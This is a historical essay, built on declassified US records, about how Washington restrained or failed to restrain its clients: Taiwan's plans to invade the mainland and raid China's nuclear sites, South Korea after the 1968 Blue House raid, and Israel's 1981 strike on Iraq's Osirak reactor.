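In February 1962 Chiang told William Bundy, a visiting Pentagon official, that he wanted to counterattack. He wanted "tacit agreement" and perhaps some secret help with supplies, but did not ask for American troops. The American ambassador, Everett Drumright, thought Chiang had little real intelligence about the mainland and was relying on assumptions. In the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Republic of China*, Drumright still advised against a flat refusal, because it might lead Chiang to try "some risky adventure" on his own. Drumright evidently did not think the 1954 notes were enough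 to prevent that.

Kennedy then sent Averell Harriman, the assistant secretary of state for the Far East, to see Chiang. The instructions Kennedy approved for the visit, *Draft Message From President Kennedy to the Assistant Secretary of State* (Kennedy, 1962), began with the notes, which he expected to govern any talk of a return to the mainland. Harriman could mention the failed landing of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs the year before as proof of what bad intelligence leads to. Kennedy wrote that Washington was more likely to agree to an operation if it was small and the Nationalists handled it themselves.

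At the end of March, Kennedy and his advisers met to decide how to answer Chiang. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, called the plan nonsense and thought the idea of keeping the American part secret equally absurd. Roger Hilsman (1962), in *Memorandum for the Record*, wrote that everyone could take for granted that the Nationalists could not get back to the mainland. The choice was between rejecting the plan and playing for time. Hilsman feared that a rejection would make Taipei start a public campaign among its American supporters, known as the China lobby, and that playing for time would draw Washington in step by step, as had happened in Cuba.

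Kennedy stalled by proposing to prepare two C-123 transport aircraft for the Nationalists in the United States. Ray Cline, the CIA's chief in Taipei, said he had to take back something tangible, so Kennedy offered to train Chinese crews in the United States too. The aircraft would not go to Taiwan without a further decision, which he put off until he had seen the intelligence available in October. In exchange he wanted Taipei to stop talking publicly about a return to the mainland.

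The State Department's *Memorandum to the Chief of the Central Intelligence Agency Station in Taipei* (1962) allowed Cline to follow planning for a single drop of up to 200 men. Kennedy added a sentence by hand to make clear that he had not decided to go ahead. He also wanted Taipei to bear all responsibility for preparing and carrying out the drop, and he told Cline to explain the American position without giving the paper to any Chinese official.

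This concession was clever because it gave Chiang evidence that Washington took him seriously, while the aircraft he needed stayed thousands of miles away for about six months. But it also encouraged him to keep asking. Kennedy's wish to control the operation also conflicted with his wish to deny any part in it, because closer American supervision of the planning would make a denial less believable.

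Meanwhile Beijing had noticed the preparations. Alexander's *Clashes on the Frontiers* recounts that China moved more than 100,000 troops to the coast opposite Taiwan in the first three weeks of June. American officials could not be sure whether they were there to repel an invasion or to seize the offshore islands. The United States and China had no diplomatic relations, but their ambassadors to Poland met regularly in Warsaw. At a meeting on 23 June, China's ambassador, Wang Bingnan, warned the United States against supporting an attack.

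By the usual account, the American ambassador, John Cabot, assured him that Washington did not intend to support one in existing circumstances. This fits the State Department's *Index* to its records for these years, which lists Cabot's report of a Warsaw meeting in this period under both the Chinese and American positions on a return to the mainland. On 27 June Kennedy said publicly that the United States opposed the use of force in the area.

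Restraining Chiang privately would not have been enough, because Beijing could see Nationalist preparations and American aid and might have attacked first if it took them for preparations for a joint invasion. The assurance reduced that danger. It also made it harder for Chiang to start a war and count on Beijing to assume that the Americans were behind him. But Beijing might think it could now take the offshore islands easily. Robertson had the same worry in 1954, when he wanted to keep the Communists guessing about those islands.

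Chiang persisted, and that summer he asked for the landing ships and bombers that a real invasion would need. Alan Kirk, the new American ambassador, was inclined to tell him frankly that the answer was no. In a reply cleared by the White House, *Message From the Assistant Secretary of State for Far Eastern Affairs*, Harriman (1962) told Kirk to refuse "under present circumstances" and offer to reconsider if they changed. The two C-123s could now go to Taiwan, but only for small drops. Harriman did not want to send more aircraft, because Chiang might take them as a sign that Washington would agree to a 200-man drop, which it now opposed.

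Harriman would support drops of up to 20 men if the Nationalists proposed them. He saw no hurry to find out whether such teams could survive on the mainland. The drops were useful to Washington mainly for "anticipating, containing and diverting" Chiang's pressure for something bigger. Harriman also let Kirk encourage the Nationalists to study a landing in support of a widespread uprising, hoping that working through the problems would discourage Chiang. But he warned Kirk to avoid any appearance of joint planning.

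The message ends with a report that Chiang had said he might resign and lead a revolutionary movement. Robertson had wanted a promise between governments because it would survive a change of leaders. But such a promise restrains a personal ruler only if he means to stay in office, since a ruler who left could claim that it no longer bound him while his old subordinates went on obeying him. Harriman thought Chiang could not do this in good faith, and suspected that he was only trying to frighten Washington into helping him.

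### China's nuclear sites

Taiwan also proposed attacking a rival's technical project, China's nuclear program, and the United States was tempted to attack it too. Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test might be the worst event of the 1960s. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified records to trace what he and his advisers considered doing about it. William Foster, who ran the government's arms control agency, recalled Kennedy musing that "an anonymous airplane" might take out the Chinese facilities.

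In April 1963 the American military chiefs sent the secretary of defence a study of ways to make China accept a ban on nuclear tests. The options included air strikes on nuclear sites, a Nationalist invasion of the mainland and a South Korean invasion of North Korea. Washington had been trying to prevent both invasions for a decade. General Curtis LeMay, who signed the covering memorandum, thought overt force was unrealistic without Soviet help. Still, the list shows how easily a patron can become less interested in restraining a client when it wants to use that client against a common rival.

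Kennedy approached the Soviet Union first. In July he told Harriman, who was in Moscow to negotiate a test ban, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China's programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. On 31 July the Pentagon asked the military chiefs to plan a conventional attack that would delay the programme as much as possible.

Chiang's son, General Chiang Ching-kuo, who ran Taiwan's security services, came to Washington in September. Burr and Richelson suppose he feared that a nuclear-armed China would end any hope of returning to the mainland. On 10 September he proposed to McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, that Nationalist commandos attack the nuclear installations with American transport and technical help. Bundy did not want to help the Nationalists seize territory, because that might start a major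 war or push Beijing and Moscow back together, but a raid on the nuclear programme appealed to him more. He told Chiang that the United States was "very interested" in whether they could plan something to delay the programme, but that any such plan needed careful study.

Kennedy saw Chiang the next day and asked whether aircraft could carry 300 to 500 men as far as Baotou, in Inner Mongolia, without being shot down. Chiang replied that CIA officials had called the operation feasible. Kennedy said he did not want another Bay of Pigs and asked for better intelligence about the mainland.

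A few days later Chiang and John McCone, the head of the CIA, agreed to set up a joint group to study raids by Nationalist teams on the nuclear sites. The top authorities on both sides had to approve any operation. This repeated the rule of 1954, but now the two sides were trying to find a plan they could both approve. What the group did remains unknown. In the autumn of 1963 the Nationalists tried and failed to fly an American U-2 spy plane over Baotou to learn whether a suspected reactor there was running. The CIA went on considering sabotage teams until at least early 1964.

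Kennedy was right to doubt the intelligence. American analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, which comes from a reactor. The plant at Baotou in fact made nuclear fuel components and a uranium compound used in enrichment. The enrichment took place at Lanzhou, which the CIA had not yet recognised as an enrichment plant in 1962. A successful raid on Baotou might have slowed the programme, but the commandos would not have found the reactor that the planners wanted to destroy.

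Meanwhile, opinion in Washington had begun to shift. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued in a series of studies from 1963 onwards that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in East Asia. According to Burr and Richelson (2001), in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964*, he argued against an attack because the United States could not be sure of destroying everything, China could rebuild, and the political damage would be heavy and lasting. The military chiefs finished their own plan for air strikes in December 1963, but it needed so many sorties that they suggested looking at nuclear weapons instead.

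In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers recommended against an unprovoked American attack, though they still hoped for joint action with Moscow. China tested its bomb on 16 October. The bomb used enriched uranium, which surprised American intelligence.

Cline flew to Taipei a week later and briefed Chiang Kai-shek on 24 October, according to the *Report of Meeting Between Chinese Nationalist Officials and Dr. Ray S. Cline*. Chiang told him that no explanation could undo the test's psychological effect on Asia. He challenged the United States to give him the means to destroy the installations, which it did not do. The embassy judged that the briefing had raised Nationalist confidence.

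McGeorge Bundy later dismissed all this as "talk, not serious planning or real intent". Burr and Richelson show that the planning was real, but it is less clear that Kennedy ever came close to ordering an attack. Kennedy's objections were practical, and he might have approved an attack if he had had a better plan and Soviet consent, so a patron's veto protects the rival's project only as long as the patron thinks the attack is a bad idea.

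### What held Chiang back

Chiang could not invade the mainland without American help. Yeh admitted in 1954 that Taiwan's legislators knew "all too well" that their government was helpless to retake the mainland alone, and little had changed by 1962. Chiang needed landing ships and bombers, and only the United States was likely to supply them. Even without the notes, Washington could have stopped an invasion by refusing to provide this equipment. The commando raid also depended on American transport.

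Lack of means doesn't fully explain Chiang's restraint. He had a large army, an air force and garrisons a few miles from the Chinese coast. He could have started a war he was bound to lose alone, hoping the Americans would rescue him, as Onea thinks the Ottomans did in 1853. Drumright feared something like this. Fear of losing American protection probably did more to stop Chiang than any shortage of ships, because without it the Communists might have taken Taiwan. But the evidence is mostly American, so it shows more about what officials thought would restrain Chiang than about what he was thinking.

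Chiang may also have been less determined than he sounded. Koo said the hope of return kept the Nationalists going whether or not it was well founded, so Chiang had reason to keep planning and asking even if he expected Washington to refuse. If it did, he could blame Washington. But he did have real plans, and in 1961 he set up an office to prepare an invasion.

The notes were probably weakest as a physical or legal barrier and mattered more because they let Washington hold Chiang back by delaying. A client that has promised only to consult can hear its patron out and then attack, but Chiang needed agreement. He still lacked it while the Americans trained crews, asked for intelligence or waited for October, so Kennedy never had to give a final no. The notes also gave Kennedy something to cite to Chiang at the start of every discussion, and they made Cabot more believable when he told Beijing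 that no attack had American support.

This fits part of Cha's argument about control through dependence, but the effect of the notes is hard to separate from the effect of the dependence. Yeh said his government had obeyed the secret promise before the notes existed, and the Americans continued to withhold equipment afterwards. The case would be a much better test of what the notes could do if the Nationalists had been able to invade alone.

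Small raids continued throughout. The notes formally covered them, but Washington often approved and sometimes suggested them, because they kept Chiang occupied and seemed unlikely to start a war. Beijing announced at the end of 1962 that it had wiped out nine Nationalist teams, 172 men in all, since October. In August 1965 Chinese boats sank two Nationalist warships that were on their way to land a reconnaissance party. Chiang's invasion planning declined after those losses and another naval defeat that November.

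## Reassurance, money and command: South Korea after the 1968 raid

Park Chung Hee needed American transport much less than Chiang did, because his army faced North Korea's across a narrow demilitarized zone. Washington had no written veto over him, but it could influence him in other ways. An American general commanded his troops, the United States paid for much of their upkeep, and it had promised to protect South Korea, though Park had begun to doubt that promise.

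### A promise made before Vance arrived

On the night of 21 January 1968, 31 North Korean commandos in South Korean uniforms marched towards the Blue House with orders to kill Park. Police stopped them about 800 metres away according to *A Continuous Nightmare*, a chapter of a US Army history of the border fighting, or 300 yards away according to Vance. The commandos had crossed a stretch of the border that American troops guarded, and Park partly blamed the United States.

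After North Korea seized the *Pueblo* two days later, Washington sent six aircraft carriers and almost 200 land-based combat aircraft to the region. Without consulting Park, it also opened talks with North Korea about the ship's crew. President Johnson acknowledged in a letter to Park that South Korean officials, officers and newspapers had concluded that the United States wanted a separate deal over its ship and was neglecting the threat to South Korea (U.S. State Department, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Korea*).

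Yet Park had already told Ambassador Porter on 24 January that he would take no unilateral reprisals for the raid. Porter reported by telegram that Washington had the assurance it wanted, but that "all bets are off" after another incident. When the two men met again on 2 February, Park repeated the assurance but warned that he would retaliate for the next attack unless North Korea guaranteed that it would stop. Both exchanges are in the published State Department records.

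So Pressman's rule counts Vance's mission as a success because of a promise Park had already made. Vance had to keep that promise from lapsing while Park was becoming "increasingly obsessed" with striking back, according to a State Department briefing. Vance also had to get some commitment about the next raid.

Park wanted to prevent further raids as well as take revenge. He told Porter that North Korea had another 2,400 men with the same training, in six centres, and that he would like to destroy them all in one blow. He was convinced that somebody would have to do it sooner or later, or they would keep coming. Sympathy from Washington might calm his anger, but it would not remove this threat.

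### What Vance refused

Vance wanted South Korea to take no independent military action against the North, dampen public demands for retaliation, and accept private American talks with North Korea about the *Pueblo*.

Seoul wanted more from the visit. On 10 February, a foreign ministry official told the embassy that the two countries should announce that they would strike "at root source" if North Korean intrusions continued, and suggested guerrilla training camps as targets. According to the State Department record, he also wanted a document stating that Johnson could send troops into combat without waiting for Congress. The South Koreans were worried about the treaty's clause on constitutional processes, which gave Washington a way out of defending them.

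When Vance met Park on 12 February, Park argued that Kim Il-Sung respected only force and that retaliation would not lead to war. A U.S. State Department telegram sent to help Vance countered that nothing would stop the North from bombing Seoul if South Korean aircraft bombed Pyongyang, and that neither army could break through the other at the border. A policy of reprisals would therefore end either in full-scale war or in a return to the old stalemate after damage to both sides. The telegram did not rule out future reprisals, but said that they should be deliberate and that South Korea should prepare its cities first.

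The next day Park's ministers accepted that the United States would respond to an open invasion, which left the question of commandos and saboteurs. Vance told them that nobody could define in advance how much raiding and sabotage would justify a response that risked war. He said the two governments should consult after any incident and then decide together. According to the State Department, the Koreans seemed to agree, at least for the moment.

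He had good reason to avoid an automatic pledge. It would have let Kim decide when the United States went to war by choosing when to raid. Park's government would have had some of the same power if it could provoke Kim into raiding.

Rusk (1968), in *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Korea*, instructed Vance to also make the constitutional argument that no president could alter a treaty on his own authority.

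| What Seoul wanted | What it got |
|---|---|
| Joint and immediate retaliation for the next serious raid | A commitment to consult |
| A firmer treaty, or a secret minute promising an automatic response | Reassurance that the existing treaty stood |
| Six squadrons of F-4 fighter-bombers | One squadron |
| New arms and airfields worth about $1.5 billion in all | $100 million extra, and Vance's support for more annual aid |

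Park did not want a joint communiqué, and the two governments took ten hours to agree on its wording. It committed him to consult Washington whenever he thought South Korea was under threat, and Vance believed this had "somewhat reduced" Park's freedom of action. It also provided for a meeting between the two countries' defence ministers, who have met nearly every year since.

Park had promised to consult but not to take advice. According to State Department notes, Vance said at the White House that the consultations would be "only formalities" and that the South Koreans would act anyway. If Vance was right, Washington had gained little more than notice of an attack. Notice was still useful because it would give Bonesteel time to press Park's generals, but it would have been less useful if Park had planned a single air strike and consulted an hour beforehand.

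### The South's own raids

Vance let the Koreans choose the topics for discussion, except that he raised the South Korean teams that were crossing the border to attack the North. Most of the cabinet had not known about the teams, because the defence minister, Kim Sung-eun, controlled them personally and kept their work secret.

The Americans had found that these raids had averaged two a month over several months. In November 1967 a twelve-man team had apparently blown up a North Korean divisional headquarters and returned without a casualty. Vance suggested to the cabinet that some of the more serious North Korean attacks might have been retaliation for them, and said there was no evidence that the raids had made Kim Il-Sung more cautious.

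The count of two a month was rough, since Vance also had a list of eleven raids between 26 October and December, a much higher rate. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the American joint chiefs, said that Bonesteel had heard only rumours from advisers serving with Korean units, and that Washington could not prove the raids had happened. Johnson replied, "I would just as soon not prove it." The United States had been publicizing some 570 North Korean violations of the border, and Rusk saw that it would be awkward if the South's raids became public.

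This finding supports Vance's refusal of an automatic pledge, but it doesn't establish that the South provoked the attack on the Blue House. The North Korean unit that carried it out had been training since March 1967, months before the November raid. *New Romanian Evidence on the Blue House Raid and the USS Pueblo* (Lerner and Shin, 2012) presents telegrams from Romania's embassy in Pyongyang. The ambassador blamed only the North for the recent provocations, and Lerner thinks the telegrams clearly refute the idea that the South was equally to blame. But the ambassador may have known no more about the South's secret raids than Park's own ministers did.

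The telegrams are more useful on North Korea's relations with its own patron. One Soviet official complained that when Moscow tried to moderate Pyongyang's "warmongering state of mind", the North Koreans ignored it. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, made clear that he would not be drawn into a war with the United States over the *Pueblo*. So both superpowers feared entrapment in Korea. Vance, who probably did not know how unhappy Moscow was, recommended warning the Soviets about the danger on both sides of the border. He also thought Park took North Korea's treaties with China and the Soviet Union too lightly. Park expected both countries to stay out, and he may have been closer to the truth about Moscow than the Americans realized.

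### What the money bought

Johnson offered Park $100 million in military aid in his letter, and asked Congress for it on 8 February, the day before he appointed Vance. His aide Bromley Smith noted, in the U.S. State Department file on the offer, that Johnson wanted Porter to make clear that the arms depended on South Korea keeping its troops in Vietnam. *A Continuous Nightmare* describes Vance offering the money in return for a vow not to go north, but the documents don't support this.

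The money must have made restraint easier for Park to defend, though it was not exactly a payment for restraint. In his letter, Johnson told Park that a visibly stronger South Korea would be a "moral and psychological defeat" for the North. He also listed equipment that Washington had already offered in connection with sending more Korean troops to Vietnam, including two destroyers, a company of helicopters and $32 million worth of gear for catching infiltrators. Some of the arms were thus meant both to reassure Park about the North and to compensate him for help in Vietnam.

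American officials chose the new package largely for its effect on South Korean opinion. They asked Bonesteel whether a squadron of eighteen F-4s would be enough, at about $60 million including spares and pilot training. Vance thought catching infiltrators mattered far more than jets, and warned Park that six squadrons would be ruinously expensive. But he told Johnson that the South Koreans had to have some F-4s "for public consumption". The final package contained one F-4 squadron, small arms for a reserve force, support for the police and M-16 rifles, according to a note in *Telegram From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson in Texas* (Rostow, 1968).

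The F-4s were a clear case of Vance's dilemma about arms, because they were little use against infiltrators on foot but well suited to bombing a training camp in North Korea. The barrier along the border was a better substitute. By 30 July 1968 a chain-link fence ran the whole length of the demilitarized zone's southern edge, with troops and helicopters ready to chase anyone who crossed it. The American division guarding part of the line claimed to have killed or turned back 25 of 27 agents between June and November, but nobody can be sure how many others crossed undetected.

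Vance also recommended raising annual military aid from $160 million to between $200 million and $210 million. About 85 per cent of the existing aid went on maintaining the forces South Korea already had, which left roughly $24 million a year for anything new. The increase would have more than doubled that amount if maintenance costs had stayed the same, but they were rising and would have absorbed some of it.

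The maintenance money was potentially strong leverage, because the South Korean army would have decayed without it, but Vance's reports do not mention any threat to cut it. In his account, the threats that seem to have shaken the South Koreans were about American troops.

### The American general and the Korean army

Operational control dated from July 1950, in the first weeks of the Korean War. North Korea had captured Seoul, and Rhee gave command of his forces to Douglas MacArthur, the American general who led the United Nations Command, for as long as hostilities lasted. An agreed minute of November 1954 kept South Korean forces under the United Nations Command while it was responsible for the country's defence. In the same document, the United States promised about $700 million in aid.

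By 1968 the authority belonged to Bonesteel, who also commanded the US Eighth Army and all American forces in Korea, as the U.S. Army's *Still the Forgotten War* explains. South Korean officials complained that their commanders needed his permission even to use combat troops against intruders deep inside the country. They wanted to act first and notify him afterwards, and to chase raiders back across the border. But they did not ask Vance to end the arrangement, which also tied the United States to their defence.

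Bonesteel's orders reached South Korean soldiers through South Korean officers, and Park knew from experience how much that mattered. In May 1961 troops under the United Nations Command had joined his coup without the Command's permission. Its commander at the time, General Carter Magruder, publicly called on the army to support the elected government, but the army did not. The secret raids of 1967 showed another gap in Bonesteel's control, because the defence minister could send a dozen men across the border without going through him.

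Bonesteel had good sources among the generals. Vance reported that the military chiefs understood the danger of attacking alone, would tell Bonesteel what Park had ordered, and would "drag their feet". When Park issued orders while drinking, his generals waited until the next morning and forgot about them if he did not mention them again. One general told Bonesteel that he was terrified of unilateral action but would have to obey if the order came. Clark Clifford, the incoming defence secretary, called this "a weak reed".

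In practice, operational control served more as an early warning than as a veto. It was more useful against a large offensive, which many officers would have had to prepare, than against a small raid. The generals' delays worked best on orders given in anger, because a leader who had calmly decided on an attack weeks earlier would have given them less excuse to wait.

Some of Park's civilian advisers also wanted American help in restraining him. On 14 February, Prime Minister Chung Il-kwon and Park's principal secretary, Yi Hu-rak, took Vance aside and, according to the State Department telegram, urged him to tell Park that he must not act alone and that doing so would seriously endanger American support. Vance doubted that anyone except perhaps Yi would challenge Park directly. As a foreign envoy, he could give Park a warning that Park's own advisers could not, much as American pressure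 in 1991 strengthened the Israeli officers who already opposed retaliating.

Bonesteel's warning that he would recommend withdrawing American troops could make South Korean leaders fear for their country's future protection, but it could not have kept the United States out of a war that Park started. Americans would almost certainly have been fighting in it before anyone could withdraw them. The troops were deployed across two of the most likely invasion routes, their aircraft were parked wing to wing on six airfields, and some 12,000 American civilians lived in the country, mostly near Seoul.

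### South Korea's troops in Vietnam

Park also had leverage over the United States. South Korea had about 50,000 troops in Vietnam, more than any other outside ally of the United States, according to NZPA-Reuter's *JOHNSON BOUND FOR HONOLULU TALKS*. Park had tried to bargain with these deployments before. *Myopia in Korea* (Mills, 2024) recounts that Seoul asked in 1965 and 1966 for a treaty that would oblige the United States to intervene if North Korea attacked. Washington accepted the troops but refused the treaty both times.

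In February 1968 the threat was more serious. The Tet Offensive, a wave of communist attacks across South Vietnam, had begun on 30 January, and politicians in Seoul were talking about bringing soldiers home to face the North. Rusk told Vance he could answer that only an American division from Korea could replace a Korean division in Vietnam, so Park would lose American protection if he withdrew troops.

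On 14 February, Chung told Vance that the National Assembly might force the government to withdraw its troops from Vietnam. Vance replied flatly that the United States would then withdraw its own troops from Korea. Chung "gasped, sputtered" and fetched Yi to hear the warning. Park later personally assured Vance that the South Korean troops would stay in Vietnam.

This threat was probably more believable than most that patrons make. Washington was short of soldiers and might well have needed to move that division, so moving it would have looked more like filling a gap than punishing an ally. Park also had much more to lose than Washington. Losing Korean troops would have made the war in Vietnam harder for the United States, but South Korea might have had to face the North alone if American troops left.

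Park still had some leverage, because Johnson wanted another Korean division for Vietnam. Johnson would have liked Vance to ask for it, but Rusk objected to adding the request to Vance's agenda, and Johnson gave way "most reluctantly". He returned to the subject when he met Park in Honolulu in April. The U.S. State Department's *Talking points for President Johnson* (1968) mention up to perhaps 5,000 more men and advise Johnson to raise the subject in private, because "the price would go up" if Park's ministers were present.

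Park sent no more combat troops. The *Intelligence Information Cable From the Central Intelligence Agency*, written after the summit, reports a suggestion that he made up his mind once it was clear Johnson would not offer much more than the $100 million. Refusing a new request was safer for Park than recalling troops already fighting, and it gave Washington no obvious reason to retaliate.

The bargain lasted only until 1971, when President Nixon withdrew one of the two American divisions from South Korea, although Park had kept his side and still had tens of thousands of troops in Vietnam. Park then began a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly because he doubted American protection, and Washington spent much of the 1970s trying to stop it.

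### The attacks that followed

Park's warning about the next raid was soon tested. In the autumn of 1968, about 120 North Korean commandos landed on the east coast around Ulchin and Samcheok and killed some villagers. Hughes (1968), in *Intelligence Note From the Director of the Bureau of Intelligence and Research*, notes that landings on both coasts at the start of November ended a lull in seaborne infiltration that had lasted most of the year. South Korean forces hunted the commandos down, but Park ordered no large reprisal against the North. He may not have thought he was breaking his word, since he had told Vance he was concerned about another attack on the Blue House or on something equally important.

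Park, however, was secretly preparing a reprisal. In April 1968, two months after Vance left, the South Korean air force began training 31 men on the island of Silmido to enter Pyongyang and kill Kim Il-Sung, the same number as the North Korean team sent to kill Park. The mission never went ahead, and the usual explanation is that the two Koreas were moving towards talks by the early 1970s. In August 1971 the surviving recruits killed most of their guards, seized a bus and headed for Seoul, where most of them died in a confrontation with security forces.

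A promise to consult before retaliating did not stop Park from building the means to retaliate. The Silmido unit, hidden on an island, was a small secret force like the defence minister's raiding teams, the kind that operational control was bad at catching. If Park had sent it, Washington might not have known about the attack until North Korea reported it.

The closest parallel to the Blue House raid came on 9 October 1983. North Korean agents bombed a mausoleum in Rangoon, Burma, minutes before South Korea's president, Chun Doo-hwan, was due to arrive. They killed 21 people, including four South Korean cabinet ministers. Park's position in 1968 would have called for retaliation. Some of Chun's commanders wanted to bomb the North, and the United States urged restraint. Chun told his officers not to act without his orders and did not retaliate. The economy was growing fast and Seoul was due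 to host the 1988 Olympics, which gave him strong reasons of his own to hold back, so it is hard to say how much the American advice influenced him.

Seoul was freer to act after the United States handed back peacetime operational control in 1994. When North Korea shelled the island of Yeonpyeong on 23 November 2010, killing two marines and two civilians, the South's artillery on the island returned fire within minutes. President Lee Myung-bak's government also considered air strikes. Robert Gates, the American defence secretary, wrote in his memoirs that South Korea's original plans for retaliation had seemed disproportionate, and that he, President Obama and other senior Americans had spent days on the telephone with their counterparts to calm things down. South Korea did not carry out the air strikes. Gates had an interest in presenting this as an American success, but his account suggests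 that a patron can still restrain a client after giving up formal command.

South Korea afterwards loosened its rules for returning fire and promised a harsher response next time. In March 2013 it signed a plan with the United States for responding jointly to North Korean provocations, with South Korea leading and the United States supporting. Park had asked for an agreed policy of retaliation in 1968, but Vance had refused. The new plan did not make retaliation automatic, but Washington had apparently decided that helping to plan South Korean retaliation would give it more influence over what South Korea did.

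## Strikes on weapons projects that the patron did not stop

Israel destroyed a nuclear reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, both times without American consent. Both were fairly pure cases of preventive attack. Unlike Taiwan, which had needed American aircraft to reach China's nuclear sites, Israel could reach its targets alone.

Four questions bear on why restraint failed: whether Israel needed American help, whether Washington knew in time, whether it offered an alternative that Israel believed in, and whether it punished Israel afterwards.

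### Osirak, 1981

In 1976 Iraq bought a research reactor, known as Osirak, from France for Tuwaitha, outside Baghdad. Italy supplied other nuclear technology. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted international inspection, but Israeli Prime Minister Menachem Begin was convinced that Saddam Hussein would use the reactor to make bombs.

On 17 July 1980 Begin asked the American ambassador, Samuel Lewis, to send President Carter an emotional appeal to stop further shipments of enriched uranium to Iraq. Lewis passed it on and warned that Israel might act alone within six months, possibly by bombing. He recounted this and the exchanges that followed in the cable *Israeli Strike on Iraqi Nuclear Facility*, sent two days after the raid (Lewis, 1981).

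The United States instead tried diplomacy with France and Italy. Washington did not send a reassuring reply until 22 August, and Begin answered that Israel did "not intend to rely on promises". Over the next few weeks he asked several times for news, and Lewis could only stall. On 30 September, two Iranian jets bombed the site. They did little damage but frightened away the French and Italian technicians for several months. Lewis believed that Israel had been about to attack and called it off because Iran had attacked first, in which case the Iranian raid gained more time for diplomacy than the United States did.

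Lewis last met Begin about the reactor on 17 December. He said that American and Israeli experts basically agreed about the state of Iraq's programme, and that "precipitate action" would badly set back the prospects for peace in the Middle East. His summary of the American talking points contains no threat to withhold anything. Begin thanked him and said he was still deeply worried that diplomacy was failing.

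By then Carter had lost the election, and the White House had become reluctant to keep Begin informed. Lewis had orders to report the December meeting only by letter. He recommended updating Begin every two or three months and briefing the new administration, but the talks lapsed. Ronald Reagan learned of them only after the raid. On 16 June he wrote in a *Diary Entry* (1981) that a "stack of cables & memos" had been tucked away in State Department files. The Wilson Center's *A Lesson from the 1981 Raid on Osirak* adds that Lewis had contacted Reagan's transition team himself, and suggests that Begin took the new administration's silence for consent. Lewis said only that the lapse might have contributed to the decision to strike.

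Israeli politicians did more than the Americans to delay the attack that spring. According to Time's *Attack*, Begin's government cancelled a date in February after Deputy Prime Minister Yigael Yadin repeated his strong objections. It postponed another in May after opposition leader Shimon Peres objected to the timing.

On 7 June eight F-16s, escorted by F-15s, destroyed the reactor and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Begin telephoned Lewis after the aircraft had returned. Both types of aircraft were American-made, but Israel already owned them. Its first F-16s had arrived in July 1980, the month Begin made his appeal to Carter.

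Britain and France deceived Washington about their whole plan at Suez. Israel concealed only the date of its 1981 strike, having made its intentions fairly plain the year before. The United States therefore had months to threaten or bargain, but no chance to object on the day.

Begin later explained why a client might choose not to tell its patron beforehand. In December 1981 his government extended Israeli law to the Golan Heights, which Israel had captured from Syria, again without telling Washington first. In *Statement by Prime Minister Begin on US Measures Against Israel* (Begin, 1981), he said that the Americans would have refused and that he did not want to go ahead after a refusal. By staying silent he avoided openly defying Washington, and he could present his silence as a courtesy.

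### A substitute with a deadline

Reagan wrote in his *Diary Entry* (1981) for 9 June that Begin should have told the Americans and the French, because "we could have done something to remove the threat". But Carter's officials had already been trying to remove it for months. *Diplomatic Background to Israeli Raid on Iraq's Nuclear Reactor* (Feith, 1981), a memorandum drafted for Reagan's national security adviser, Richard Allen, concluded that Israel had given the United States time to press France and Italy and that the pressure had not worked.

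The reactor's construction schedule limited how long Begin could wait. Bombing a working reactor could spread radioactive material over Baghdad, so he thought he had to attack before it started up. Lewis understood that American analysts thought the reactor was nearly ready and needed only the rest of its fuel. He accepted that Begin's short deadline was credible for anyone who shared Begin's premise that Iraq might have a bomb within one to three years. A patron that offers diplomacy in this position is asking its client to let the chance to attack pass.

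Some American officials did not share the premise. According to JTA's *Israel Defended, Criticized at House Hearings on Iraq Raid*, Walter Stoessel, a senior State Department official, told Congress that Iraq was not on the verge of building weapons and that Israel had not exhausted diplomacy. His testimony doesn't contradict Lewis, because a reactor can be weeks from operating but years from producing a bomb.

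Washington may also have had a better argument than the ones it used. Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981* (2021), which reprints a National Security Archive introduction to the declassified records, describes secret French measures to make the reactor's fuel harder to use in weapons, such as irradiating the uranium before delivery so that it would be dangerous to handle. France told Washington about these measures, but nobody has established whether Israel knew. The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear* (2021) draws on the same records to suggest that the Europeans had already contained the danger. That may be too strong, since American intelligence suspected by the end of 1980 that Iraq had received some plutonium from Italy. In any case, Begin distrusted the French, and a client has no reason to delay a strike because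 of a safeguard it doesn't know about or doesn't trust.

### Four fighters and a resolution

Reagan's advisers disagreed about how to respond. The Israeli ambassador, Ephraim Evron, reported in the Israel Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Telegram from Washington embassy to Foreign Office* (1981) that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger had wanted to stop all military aid. Secretary of State Alexander Haig opposed this, and they settled on holding back the next four F-16s. Haig then told Evron that he agreed with Israel's complaints and was certain the suspension would end before Begin visited in September. Israel therefore knew before Washington announced the penalty that the secretary of state thought it unjust and expected it to be short.

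The law did not require even this suspension. Israel's arms agreement allowed it to use American weapons only in self-defence. Robert Kimmitt, a National Security Council official, explained in *Israeli Strike* (Kimmitt, 1981) that if the president found that Israel had substantially violated the agreement, deliveries would have to stop until Israel promised not to do it again, though the president could waive this for some sales on grounds of national security. The administration told Congress that there might have been a violation but never decided whether there had been, so it never had to ask for the promise.

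American officials also found it hard to act surprised. The memorandum that Feith drafted warned Reagan that a careless public statement might provoke Israel into issuing "accurate contradictions" about what Carter's officials had known. The Wilson Center's archival study, *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor*, finds that the administration softened its approach as it learned about the earlier talks. Haig proposed condemning Israel harshly but drawing "the line on punishment". A patron that does little about warnings of an attack may find it awkward to punish the attack later.

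On 19 June the United States and the other fourteen members of the UN Security Council voted for *Resolution 487 (1981)*. They strongly condemned the attack, called on Israel not to repeat it and said that Iraq was entitled to redress. The resolution imposed no sanctions, and Haig had already told Evron that the United States would veto any.

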